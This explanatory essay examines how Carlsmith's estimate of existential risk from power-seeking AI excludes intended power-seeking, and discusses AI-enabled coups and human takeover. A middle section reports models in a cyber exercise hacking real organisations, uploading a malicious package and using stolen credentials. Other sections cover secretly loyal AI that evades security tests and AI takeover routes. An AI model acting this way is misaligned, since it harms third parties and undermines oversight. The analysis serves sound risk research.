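# How excluding intended power-seeking shapes published AI existential risk estimates

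## How a step-by-step estimate of AI existential risk is made

An existential risk estimate for artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI will ruin humanity's long-term prospects by some date. The exact question differs from one estimate to the next. One of the best-known estimates, about 5%, comes from *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, a report the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It is the probability that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways their designers did not intend and permanently disempower humanity by doing so. The estimate excludes AI that seeks power because its makers want it to, however bad the result.

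Carlsmith made his estimate by splitting one large question into six smaller ones, giving each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. The post that released the draft, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, describes its contents as his personal, rough and unstable views, not those of Open Philanthropy.

### Two definitions

Carlsmith takes the term "existential catastrophe" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and any future in which people survive but permanently lose almost all the value their future could have had. Ord counts any new kinds of moral agent that people give rise to as part of humanity, so the end of the human species would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

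"Potential" is harder to define, and Ord deliberately leaves its meaning open. If it means the best future still available, then very good futures remain available even under a permanent dictatorship, though only in the sense that the dictator could choose them. If it means the expected value of the future, then bad news, such as learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought, could be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith notes both problems without resolving them, and loosely treats an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

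Carlsmith coined the other term, APS system, for an AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He counts capability as advanced if it exceeds that of the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. This requires less than human-level ability at every task, and many smaller systems working together can meet the requirement. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The Go program AlphaGo does this, unlike a thermostat or a language model that writes a business plan on request, if writing the plan serves no objective of the model's.

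AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only a Go board. A strategically aware planner could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith's *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, from a March 2022 talk, explains why the definition includes planning and strategic awareness. The worry is that a capable AI will seek power as a means to its other objectives, and an AI that has no objectives, or doesn't understand how power would help achieve them, has no such motive.

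### The six premises

All six premises concern the period up to 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. The probability given to each premise after the first assumes that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
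| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways in actual use than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in all. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
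| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The conditions are what make the multiplication legitimate. For any chain of events,

P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5),

and this holds whether or not the events influence one another. It also means that nobody can lift a single line out of the table. The 40% beside the fifth premise is not Carlsmith's probability that AI will disempower humanity. It is the probability for a world in which power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The probability of getting as far as disempowerment by this route is the 5.4% in the last column.

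The word "unintended" appears in the third and fourth premises, and the fifth and sixth refer back to them, so the total covers only the risk from unintended power-seeking. Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour "misaligned" when it comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than from incompetence.

The first value, 65%, relies on other people's forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, had built a model that extrapolated trends in machine learning, starting from the computing power of the human brain. It gave a probability of more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median in April 2021 was 54% for machines matching human intelligence by 2040. For the second premise, Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a slightly indirect sense. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then there is an incentive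 to make flammable tables. He expects planning and awareness to be useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do. He assigns most of the remaining 20% to the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems could do those jobs instead.

He is more torn about the third premise, and gives it 40%. In its favour, developers select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. Against it, ordinary testing should expose many problems before release unless a system actively deceives its testers, which only a fairly particular kind of system could do successfully. But a company might misjudge how well it can control a profitable product, or knowingly release a dangerous one because a competitor is about to release its own.

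The probability rises again to 65% for the fourth premise, which assumes the world is already building systems that are both unsafe and tempting to deploy. Carlsmith equates the premise's trillion dollars of damage with about six Hurricane Katrinas. It is far less than the $16 trillion that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated Covid-19 would cost the United States. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first, and the remaining 35% largely reflects his hope that people will react to them. The fifth premise gets 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still far short of disempowering everyone. The sixth gets 95%, though he admits he had not thought about it very much.

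The two premises at 40% together divide the total by more than six, while the other four together divide it by about three.

### How firm the 5% is

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The draft's introduction attaches the note to scenarios in which all six premises hold. The note does not break the estimate down by premise. If the first premise, about APS systems, were certain, the product would be 7.9%, and if the second were certain as well, it would be 9.9%. So at least one of the last four premises, which concern unintended power-seeking and its consequences, must have risen.

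A shorter version of the report followed in March 2023. Carlsmith (2023) announced it in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* with a passage from its conclusion, where the only percentage is the total, greater than 10%. He describes the steps in words, calling powerful AI agents "more likely than not" within his lifetime and saying it is "quite plausible" that keeping them from seeking power in unintended ways will be difficult. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), an Oxford University Press collection, includes this version as a chapter. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), one of the collection's editors, restates the chapter's six premises, also without percentages. Neither the announcement nor the restatement gives revised values for the six premises, so anyone who wants to redo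 the calculation has to start from the 2021 values.

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises were rough. When he used low-end and high-end values, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. The range is the same in the first draft and in the version he posted the next year, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The disagreement about each premise need not be extreme to produce this spread, since six premises at 86% each multiply to 40%, and six at 32% each multiply to 0.1%. Drawing the values at random from ranges narrowed the spread a bit, though Carlsmith warns that this method misses some of the ways the premises are related. His own central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

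Carlsmith had two broader doubts. Detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also talks about AI risk mostly with people who already worry about it, and he expects this to bias his judgement in ways he cannot fully correct.

### Why anyone splits the risk into steps

Carlsmith assigns probabilities to his six premises partly because a phrase like "significant risk" communicates even less than rough numbers do. He does not think the premises are precise enough for a prediction market, and he asks readers to hold the values very lightly. The larger benefit of separate estimates is that people who disagree can find out where. In his 2022 talk, Carlsmith presented the detailed argument as a way to see what role each claim plays.

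Rohin Shah, a researcher who wrote for the Alignment Newsletter, filled in his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided that he had set the fourth premise too low and moved to about 4%. He attributed most of the remaining difference to his greater optimism about possible remedies, which readers could not have learned from the two totals alone. Shah also called the gap between the totals tiny next to the overall uncertainty, which is surely right.

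Thorstad disagrees much more sharply. He calls the premises a leading formulation of the argument but attacks the support for the third and fourth. Both rely on the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals, so capable agents will tend to pursue it. Thorstad replies that usefulness is not enough. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument requires AI systems to care so little about the consequences that they would disempower everyone to gain power, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish this. A reader whom Thorstad persuades to lower the probability of the third premise from 40% to 10%, without changing the others, gets an overall estimate of 1.3%.

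The usual objection to many-step arguments is that they make the final probability too low. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added step lowers the product further. They also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they set the probabilities of later ones too low. Carlsmith cites the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for this problem, the "multiple stage fallacy", and replies that an argument with very few steps can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

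Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises: 65% that APS systems become feasible, 35% that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 20% that the unsafe ones then disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, so using fewer steps did not raise the total. This is weak evidence against the objection, because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and concedes that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

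The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related criticism in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that the premises frame the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when the better question is how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks the framing may bias Carlsmith, the report's reviewers and its readers toward low estimates. Under Lifland's framing, the argument would list things that have to go right, and each added step would make safety look less likely. Carlsmith's appendix does include versions of the argument that work toward the conclusion "we'll be fine", but each value in them is 100% minus the matching value in the original, so they could not have produced a different answer.

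Carlsmith agrees with the critics that a catastrophe of the kind he has in mind could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or release one by accident, and a system that falls short of the APS definition might still seek power. The product of the premises' probabilities is therefore a lower bound even for the risk he set out to estimate, and he would add perhaps a percentage point or two. That addition covers other cases of unintended power-seeking and still excludes the risk of AI putting power into the wrong human hands.

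## What makes an AI's power-seeking "intended"

The exclusion follows from a series of definitions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, each narrower than the one before. Carlsmith starts with the challenge of "making AI go well", meaning that AI's effect on the world is good and fair, or at least not catastrophic. He takes up only one part of it, getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend. He then narrows the subject to failures that come from a system's objectives, and finally to failures in which the system seeks power.

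Carlsmith concedes that designers' intentions may be bad, but he focuses on the narrower challenge of getting AI to behave as they intend. His reason is that people who can't do this will struggle to get good results from AI, whatever their intentions. That is a fair reason to study the challenge, but it isn't evidence of how much of the danger comes from unintended behaviour. Although he calls power-seeking the most salient route to existential catastrophe, he is comparing it with other kinds of unintended behaviour, not with AI that does what bad people want.

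He also assumes that lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting a proper shutdown are generally unintended. This is reasonable for a company selling a product, but not for a designer who wants an AI to lie to, steal from or harm other people. The estimate leaves out power-seeking on behalf of such a designer.

### From unintended behaviour to misaligned power-seeking

Unintended behaviour counts as misaligned only if the system's objectives are at fault. Suppose designers build a system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it wrongly expects a share price to rise. The designers did not intend the loss, but the system was trying to do what they built it for, so the fault was in its competence. A misaligned system may be very good at what it is doing. Carlsmith compares such a system to an employee who steals from the company, rather than one who gives a bad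 presentation.

The line between objectives and competence is less clear than the stock market example suggests. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to Carlsmith that a trading system whose beliefs were reversed would make more money if it were trying to lose money. Given those beliefs, the designers would prefer the system to have the opposite objective, so in a sense its objective is the problem. Carlsmith answers that people use common sense to judge a system's objectives and abilities together, and says he has no rigorous way to trace a failure to one or the other. If the distinction proved unworkable, he would consider dropping the word "alignment" and discussing either unintended behaviour or catastrophic behaviour from any source. The second option would remove the exclusion of intended power-seeking.

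Plenty of misaligned behaviour doesn't threaten humanity's future. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the AI isn't trying to gain power and won't resist when engineers take away its control of the grid. It would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or fought to keep control. Both would be misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives.

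Carlsmith gives a long list of examples of power-seeking, including hacking, making backup copies, acquiring money or computing power, impersonating people, manipulating politics and taking control of factories. He qualifies the list with "where unintended" because a designer could order any of these acts, so seeing the act alone doesn't show whether it was intended. Intended power-seeking covers any effort to gain or keep power that the designers meant the system to make, whether for them or for itself.

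Some power-seeking is neither intended nor misaligned. An AI might take control of a computer because it mistakenly believes it has permission. Nobody intended this, but if the system's objectives are sound, this is a failure of competence, like the stock trader's.

Carlsmith calls a system fully PS-aligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if no physically possible input would lead it into misaligned power-seeking. A system is PS-aligned in practice if it avoids such behaviour on every input it actually receives. His third premise is about how hard this weaker property is to achieve. Inputs are limited to information that arrives through the channels the designers provided, such as the text a user types. Directly changing a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, does not count as an input. Carlsmith compares this to a soldier, who can count as loyal even if some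 kinds of brain surgery would make him disloyal.

### An aligned system can have terrible aims

None of these definitions sets any standard for what the designers want. In Carlsmith's example, Bob wants to maximise the number of paperclips and builds Fred, an AI with the same goal. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even if his efforts kill Bob or backfire and leave fewer paperclips than before, because his objectives are still the ones Bob intended. If Bob and Fred's project disempowered humanity, the estimate would not include it.

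Fred is fully aligned in Carlsmith's sense but not in Christiano's. Christiano calls his own definition intent alignment, and on the podcast AXRP (2021) he explained it as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. Carlsmith reads this definition as requiring more than having the same goal as you. An intent-aligned assistant forms a view about whether you want apples or oranges and acts on it, so it should change course if it learns that it guessed wrong. Fred makes paperclips because he wants paperclips, and he would keep making them if Bob changed his mind.

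An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned under both definitions. The example of misalignment Christiano gave on AXRP obscures this a bit, because it contrasts an AI that wants paperclips with a humanity that wants to flourish. His definition compares the AI with whoever is giving it instructions, and that person may not care whether humanity flourishes.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma about AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. Such an AI may take power from humanity if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, it gives whoever controls it the means to do the same. A would-be dictator needs a reasonably well-aligned AI, since he can't carry out a plan with a system that ignores his goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some alignment methods could in principle avoid the tradeoff, but many current ones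 plausibly make misuse easier. If they are right, work that lowers Carlsmith's figure could raise the misuse risk he excluded from it.

### Power-seeking that a developer expects but does not want

Carlsmith discusses the difficulty of defining "intended" in footnote 53. People can intend behaviour without foreseeing it, as AlphaGo's designers intended it to play well without foreseeing all its moves. Behaviour that people foresee without intending is harder to classify. A developer may think a system is somewhat or even highly likely to seek power, not want it to, and deploy it anyway. Carlsmith counts the resulting power-seeking as unintended, but he concedes that this "isn't particularly principled" and is not sure that anyone could draw a principled line.

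Under footnote 53, power-seeking is excluded as intended only if the designers wanted it. This matters a great deal to the estimate because part of the risk Carlsmith describes comes from companies that knowingly release dangerous systems. A reckless release stays in the estimate even if the developer thought it highly likely to go wrong. If expecting an outcome were enough to make it intended, catastrophes that companies predicted would be left out, and the figure might fall as developers came to understand the danger better.

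Carlsmith prefers the word "unwanted" for events the designers never thought about, such as an asteroid strike to which a robot has to react. He rejects it as a general term because people want many things from AI that have nothing to do with its objectives. For example, he might want AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, to help him find love, and its failure to do so would be "unwanted". He also rejects "catastrophic", partly because one AI among many could seek power without causing a catastrophe on its own.

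Indifference is harder to classify as intended or unintended. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines a business owner deciding whether to adopt an AI strategy planner that will determine whether the business thrives or struggles. The owner suspects that if such adoption continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years, but probably adopts the planner without hesitation, much as businesses that fear climate change still buy petrol vehicles. In this scenario, the systems eventually devote all the resources in the universe to many thriving twenty-first-century businesses.

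Grace finds elements of misuse, misalignment and accident in this story. The owner chose the outcome, the values it satisfied were the AI's, and the technology's makers or legislators may never have meant to leave such a decision to him. Carlsmith's definition focuses on the makers. If they would rather their product did not take over, its power-seeking is unintended, and the story falls outside an estimate that stops at 2070 only because of its date. If they care as little as the owner does, nobody wanted the takeover or objected to it, and footnote 53 doesn't settle whether the power-seeking was intended.

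### Accident, misuse and structure

Carlsmith's boundary differs from the prevailing division of AI risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe that division as one between misuse, in which people use AI unethically, and accidents, in which AI systems behave in unintended ways. Carlsmith's estimate covers only part of the accident category. It omits, for example, a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its surroundings, since that car is incompetent rather than misaligned. Using AI to take power unethically is one form of misuse, but the category also includes deepfakes and automated phishing, which need not involve seeking power.

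Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. They add a third category, structural risk, for the ways technology changes the situation people are in. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped cause a war that few participants wanted, although the railways worked as intended. AI could have a similar effect if it helped states find and destroy each other's hidden nuclear missiles, because each side would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis. Such a war could start without any AI misbehaving or even taking part in the fighting, so Carlsmith's estimate would not include it.

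Structural pressures can also contribute to catastrophes that the estimate does include. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Like the developer in footnote 53, they accepted a danger without wanting the result. If engineers under the same pressures released an AI that went on to seek power, Carlsmith would count its power-seeking as unintended.

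Researchers still use the three-way division, with variations. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which draws on evidence from 177,000 software tools, sorts the risks of AI agents into misuse, structural risk and a combined category of mistakes and misalignment. The combined category doesn't help in applying Carlsmith's definition, because it groups the failed stock trader with the thieving employee.

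### Sorting the hard cases

The clearest case the estimate excludes is an AI that seizes the state on a ruler's orders, if its designers built it to obey the ruler. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a powerful head of state could push for military AI that puts the leader's commands first, despite nominal legal constraints. If robots built this way surround the parliament on the leader's orders, they are doing what their designers intended.

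The estimate also excludes cases in which a developer secretly makes an AI loyal to one person. Davidson and colleagues think that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of this. A chief executive could direct an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached the army's robots. Those robots would look like treacherous AI to the generals, because they would pass the security tests and then turn on the people who had deployed them. The estimate would still exclude them, because the chief executive intended this behavior. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if a foreign adversary or a government official planted the loyalty and the rest of the design team intended an honest product. Carlsmith refers to "designers" as a group with one set of intentions, so it is hard to say what a divided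 team intended.

The estimate leaves out some AI takeovers as well as human takeover, because a developer might want AI to replace humanity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) includes remarks from several prominent technologists who regard AI as humanity's successor. If someone with that view built an AI to take over, and it did, no human would be in control. Most people would recognise this as a case of what Carlsmith elsewhere describes as his concern, disempowerment "imposed on us by artificial systems we've lost control over". But the AI would have done what its designer intended, as Fred did, so its power-seeking would not be misaligned.

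An AI that takes power on orders and then keeps it for itself usually falls within estimates that exclude intended power-seeking. Davidson and colleagues consider plotters who use an AI that only appears to share their aims, and who may hold power for a while before the AI takes it from them. If the AI planned this all along, its part in the coup was misaligned from the start. The case is less clear if the AI turned on the plotters because of a flaw that emerged only after they took power. By then the coup might already have disempowered everyone else. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires unintended power-seeking to disempower nearly all of humanity, and on a strict reading the unintended part of this scenario disempowered only the plotters.

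ChaosGPT, from 2023, is a case in which the user wanted an AI to seek power and the company behind the model did not. The user instructed an autonomous agent to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* reports that it compiled research on nuclear weapons and tweeted to try to influence people, but could not make long-term plans or hack computers. It was nowhere near an APS system. The Decoder, a technology news site, described it as a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model work through tasks by itself, running GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service.

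Whether ChaosGPT's power-seeking was intended depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the language model, its designer is OpenAI, which did not mean it to pursue world domination. If the system is the whole agent, its designer is the person who gave it that goal, and the power-seeking was intended. Carlsmith's definitions permit both readings. Even if OpenAI counts as the designer, the behaviour is not clearly misaligned, because a model that follows whatever instructions it receives might have weak safeguards and no flawed objective of its own.

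Thieves who retrain a stolen model are easier to classify. Carlsmith does not count changes to a model's weights as inputs, so how the model behaves after retraining doesn't show that the original was misaligned. The thieves are most naturally seen as the designers of a new system. The estimate excludes the result if they wanted that system to seek power, but includes it if they botched the retraining and the system sought power against their wishes. Thieves who only type in instructions are in the same position as the person behind ChaosGPT, and the same doubts apply.

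### When the attack was ordered but the target was not

In 2026 several AI models carried out the kind of cyberattack their developer had ordered, but against the wrong targets. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a September 2026 post by the AI company Anthropic, examines four such incidents. Testers had given Claude models an exercise to break into a fictional target machine and retrieve a secret. In the prompts, the testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

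Anthropic's first account of these events, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), treated them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. On that reading, the models resemble the stock trader, who did something unintended because of a false belief. By September, Anthropic had decided that the models were misaligned, because they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

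The strongest evidence for the later view concerns Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to get an email address, but signing up required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it turned to a free email provider. It then opened an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulation. But when researchers reran the episode from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

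Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the company's name matched the fictional target's. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This looks more like a mistake about what the testers wanted than indifference to it, although Anthropic also calls the behaviour reckless because the model almost never checked its assumption.

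Carlsmith's list of ways to seek power includes hacking and acquiring money. The models seem to have done these things only to complete the exercise, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, but Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AI that seeks power as a means to something else. The testers wanted a different attack, so on the September reading these were small cases of misaligned power-seeking, and his estimate would include a catastrophe that began in the same way.

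### Whose intention counts

Carlsmith's test refers to an AI's designers, while the one Martin uses in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* refers to its operators. Martin looks at catastrophes that result mainly from human decisions and excludes those in which an AI clearly and directly acts against its operators' decisions. Designers and operators are often the same people. In one of Martin's scenarios, a company secretly builds an aligned superintelligent AI and uses it to set up an authoritarian world government before its rivals can, so the AI is doing what both its designers and its operators want. The two tests can give different answers when one group builds a system and another runs it.

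| Case | Did the designers want this power-seeking? | Did the operators? |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler orders an AI built for obedience to seize the state | Yes | Yes |
| An army's robots are secretly loyal to the head of the company that made them | Yes | No |
| A developer builds and runs an AI to replace humanity | Yes | Yes |
| A user tells another company's model to seek power | The company did not | Yes |
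| Thieves retrain a stolen model to seek power | The thieves did, the original developer did not | Yes |
| A company runs an AI that it expects to seek power, but does not want this | No | No |
| An AI takes power on orders and keeps it for itself | Only the part it did on orders | Only the part it did on orders |
| Models hack real systems during a simulated exercise | No | No |

Carlsmith's estimate excludes the secretly loyal robots because the head of the company wanted them to seize power. Martin would also have to exclude them if he applied his rule about operators literally, because they turn on the army that runs them. That would be odd in a study of misuse, since a human decision is plainly the main cause. The case of the user who gives orders to another company's model could instead meet both tests. If the company counts as the designer and the model's obedience counts as a flaw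 in its objectives, the same catastrophe is misalignment by Carlsmith's test and misuse by Martin's. The sum of two estimates that relied on these different tests could therefore omit the robots and count the user's case twice.

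## How AI that seizes power on orders could cause an existential catastrophe

An estimate that covers only misalignment leaves out two kinds of power-seeking. A person or small group might use AI to gain lasting power over everyone else, or people who want AI to replace or rule humanity might build a system to do it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists human takeover as a challenge separate from AI takeover. It argues against the view that everything depends on alignment, with humanity permanently losing power if alignment fails and AI solving the other problems if it succeeds. A dictator with a well-aligned AI is a counterexample, because alignment would have succeeded without solving the other problems. A terrible dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe only if it were also more or less permanent, controlled most of the world, and wasted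 most of what the future could have been.

### Why rulers have always needed other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these groups can withhold its help, and Davidson and colleagues argue that this naturally spreads power through society. In selectorate theory, from political science, the "winning coalition" is the group of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the theory to AI and predicts that as AI shrinks this coalition, political systems will favour a smaller group and neglect everyone else.

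A military coup depends on what soldiers expect one another to do, as well as on force, as Davidson explained in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, drawing on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight their colleagues and would rather be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They capture radio stations and announce that the generals support them. A tenth of the army can win this way, because the soldiers who oppose the coup don't know how many others do. In mature democracies, soldiers expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution, which helps protect those countries from coups. Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies.

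A new regime still needs other people to run the country after it has won. Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one, even though the soldiers still had the guns.

### How AI could take their place

The simplest way for a leader to stop depending on people is to replace them with AI that obeys him. Robots built for obedience would not refuse illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do. The leader wouldn't need to plan a coup from the start. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that buys military robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. A US president could also argue that he is entitled to such an army as commander-in-chief. On AXRP, Davidson said this would go against the clear intention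 of the Constitution, but he was not confident that its text would forbid it. A coup could succeed during a constitutional crisis even if only a tenth of the robots followed the president and the rest did nothing.

Someone without a president's authority would have to hide the AI's loyalty to them. Developers can already train models to deceive people about the models' intentions, but Davidson and colleagues call this deception basic and easy to discover. They expect hidden loyalties to become easier to create once AI does most AI research, because a chief executive could then have AI do all the work. Outside auditors might also have much weaker AI than the company they were checking.

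Davidson was more cautious about this in the interview. Years later, someone might invent a better test and run it on a stored copy of the model. Modern armies would also use hundreds of different AI systems, and a company might find it very hard to keep secret control of enough of them. A president can demand loyalty openly, so he has less to fear from being found out.

A small group could also gain an advantage by having much better AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to leave fewer companies at the frontier, and automation to leave fewer people in each company using its best models. An executive might use such a model to plan a political campaign or break into military computers. The executive might even build an army in secret, because robots could do work that now takes thousands of people, any of whom might reveal the plan. Davidson and colleagues' longest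 fictional example combines all these methods. The head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has it build hidden loyalty to him into every later system. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project head orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

Some of this became less speculative in 2026. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes Claude Mythos as the first model to make a coup by hacking military AI feel like a near-term threat. Mythos, an Anthropic model, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities by itself. The hacking does seem near-term, but Davidson and colleagues' version of this coup also requires armies to have deployed large numbers of fully autonomous weapons, which hasn't happened yet.

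Power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. Rose Hadshar, one of the report's three authors, described such a future in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most. They are getting rich and don't object, while a handful of people decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears about them. Checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and Hadshar doubts they will keep working when leaders have huge AI workforces. Every AI in this future might do exactly what its owners want, so an estimate that covers only misalignment would exclude it.

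### One step separates this from AI takeover

Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which ranks AI takeover as the more pressing problem but points out that some of the same developments could help either misaligned AI or the people controlling AI to seize power. The two threats involve nearly the same steps.

| Step | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | Developers build AI that can overpower governments and armies | The same |
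| 2. Objectives | The AI has objectives its designers did not intend, and power would help it achieve them | The AI serves one person or a small group |
| 3. Seizure | The AI takes power by hacking, persuasion or force | The same |
| 4. Result | The AI holds power | The person or group holds power |

The only independent difference is in the second step, and it causes the difference in the fourth. In the third step, a hidden loyalty to a chief executive and a hidden objective of the AI's own would look much the same to anyone testing the system, which is why Davidson thinks most defences work against both threats. Audits that search for secret loyalties can also find misaligned objectives, and a company that monitors how its computing power is used can catch either kind of plot. He thinks the two threats might call for different decisions on whether to merge frontier AI development into one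 project. A merger might reduce reckless competition, but it would also give one group the most powerful AI and leave nobody able to check that group's power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that progress in alignment research could help a would-be dictator, because loyal military AI is a product of successful alignment. Davidson replied on AXRP that a president only has to believe that the robots are loyal. A president who is wrong about this may still overthrow the government before the AI turns on him. Better alignment would therefore raise the chance of a human takeover mainly by making cautious plotters confident enough to try.

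Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, hoped that fear of misalignment would deter plotters. A company that gives an AI a secret loyalty has shown that an AI can hide its goals, so it should worry that the AI is also hiding goals of its own. Filan suggested that the head of a company, who already has a comfortable life, wouldn't accept even a 5% chance of this. Davidson answered that a company worried about misalignment wouldn't be selling the system in the first place, and that teaching it to be loyal shouldn't make it much more likely to have other goals. But he agreed that fear of misalignment could stop a company from rushing its AI into the army, which a plotter would probably need to do. So Filan's hope is reasonable mainly for companies that take misalignment seriously.

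### The probabilities its authors give

Davidson and colleagues call the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high". On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the probability for the United States at 10%, about the same as his probability for AI takeover, and called the number "very made up". He thinks it quite likely that a few companies will control extremely capable AI and that their leaders will use it to increase their influence. He is less sure that any of them would go as far as a coup, or that it would work. He suggested there might be two uncertain steps at 40% each, which multiply to 16%, and then wondered whether to go higher, since either a president or a company could stage a coup.

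These numbers are much less worked out than Carlsmith's, and they are probabilities of a different outcome. Davidson's 10% is for a coup in one country. It doesn't account for whether the new regime would go on to control the world, or whether it would last.

A second estimate, closer to the question of existential risk, comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years. In one of the scenario's two endings, developers solve alignment and build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. The group's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, from October 2025, considers what would happen if one man got that power instead. In it, team members put the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, and they would go higher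 if they included groups of plotters. These guesses assume that the world avoids AI takeover, so a member who gave AI takeover a 50% chance would have to halve his number to get an overall probability.

*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the highest but weakest estimate, a more than 50% chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy by default. The estimate relies partly on the author's own simulation, and the author expects the post to be wrong in specific ways.

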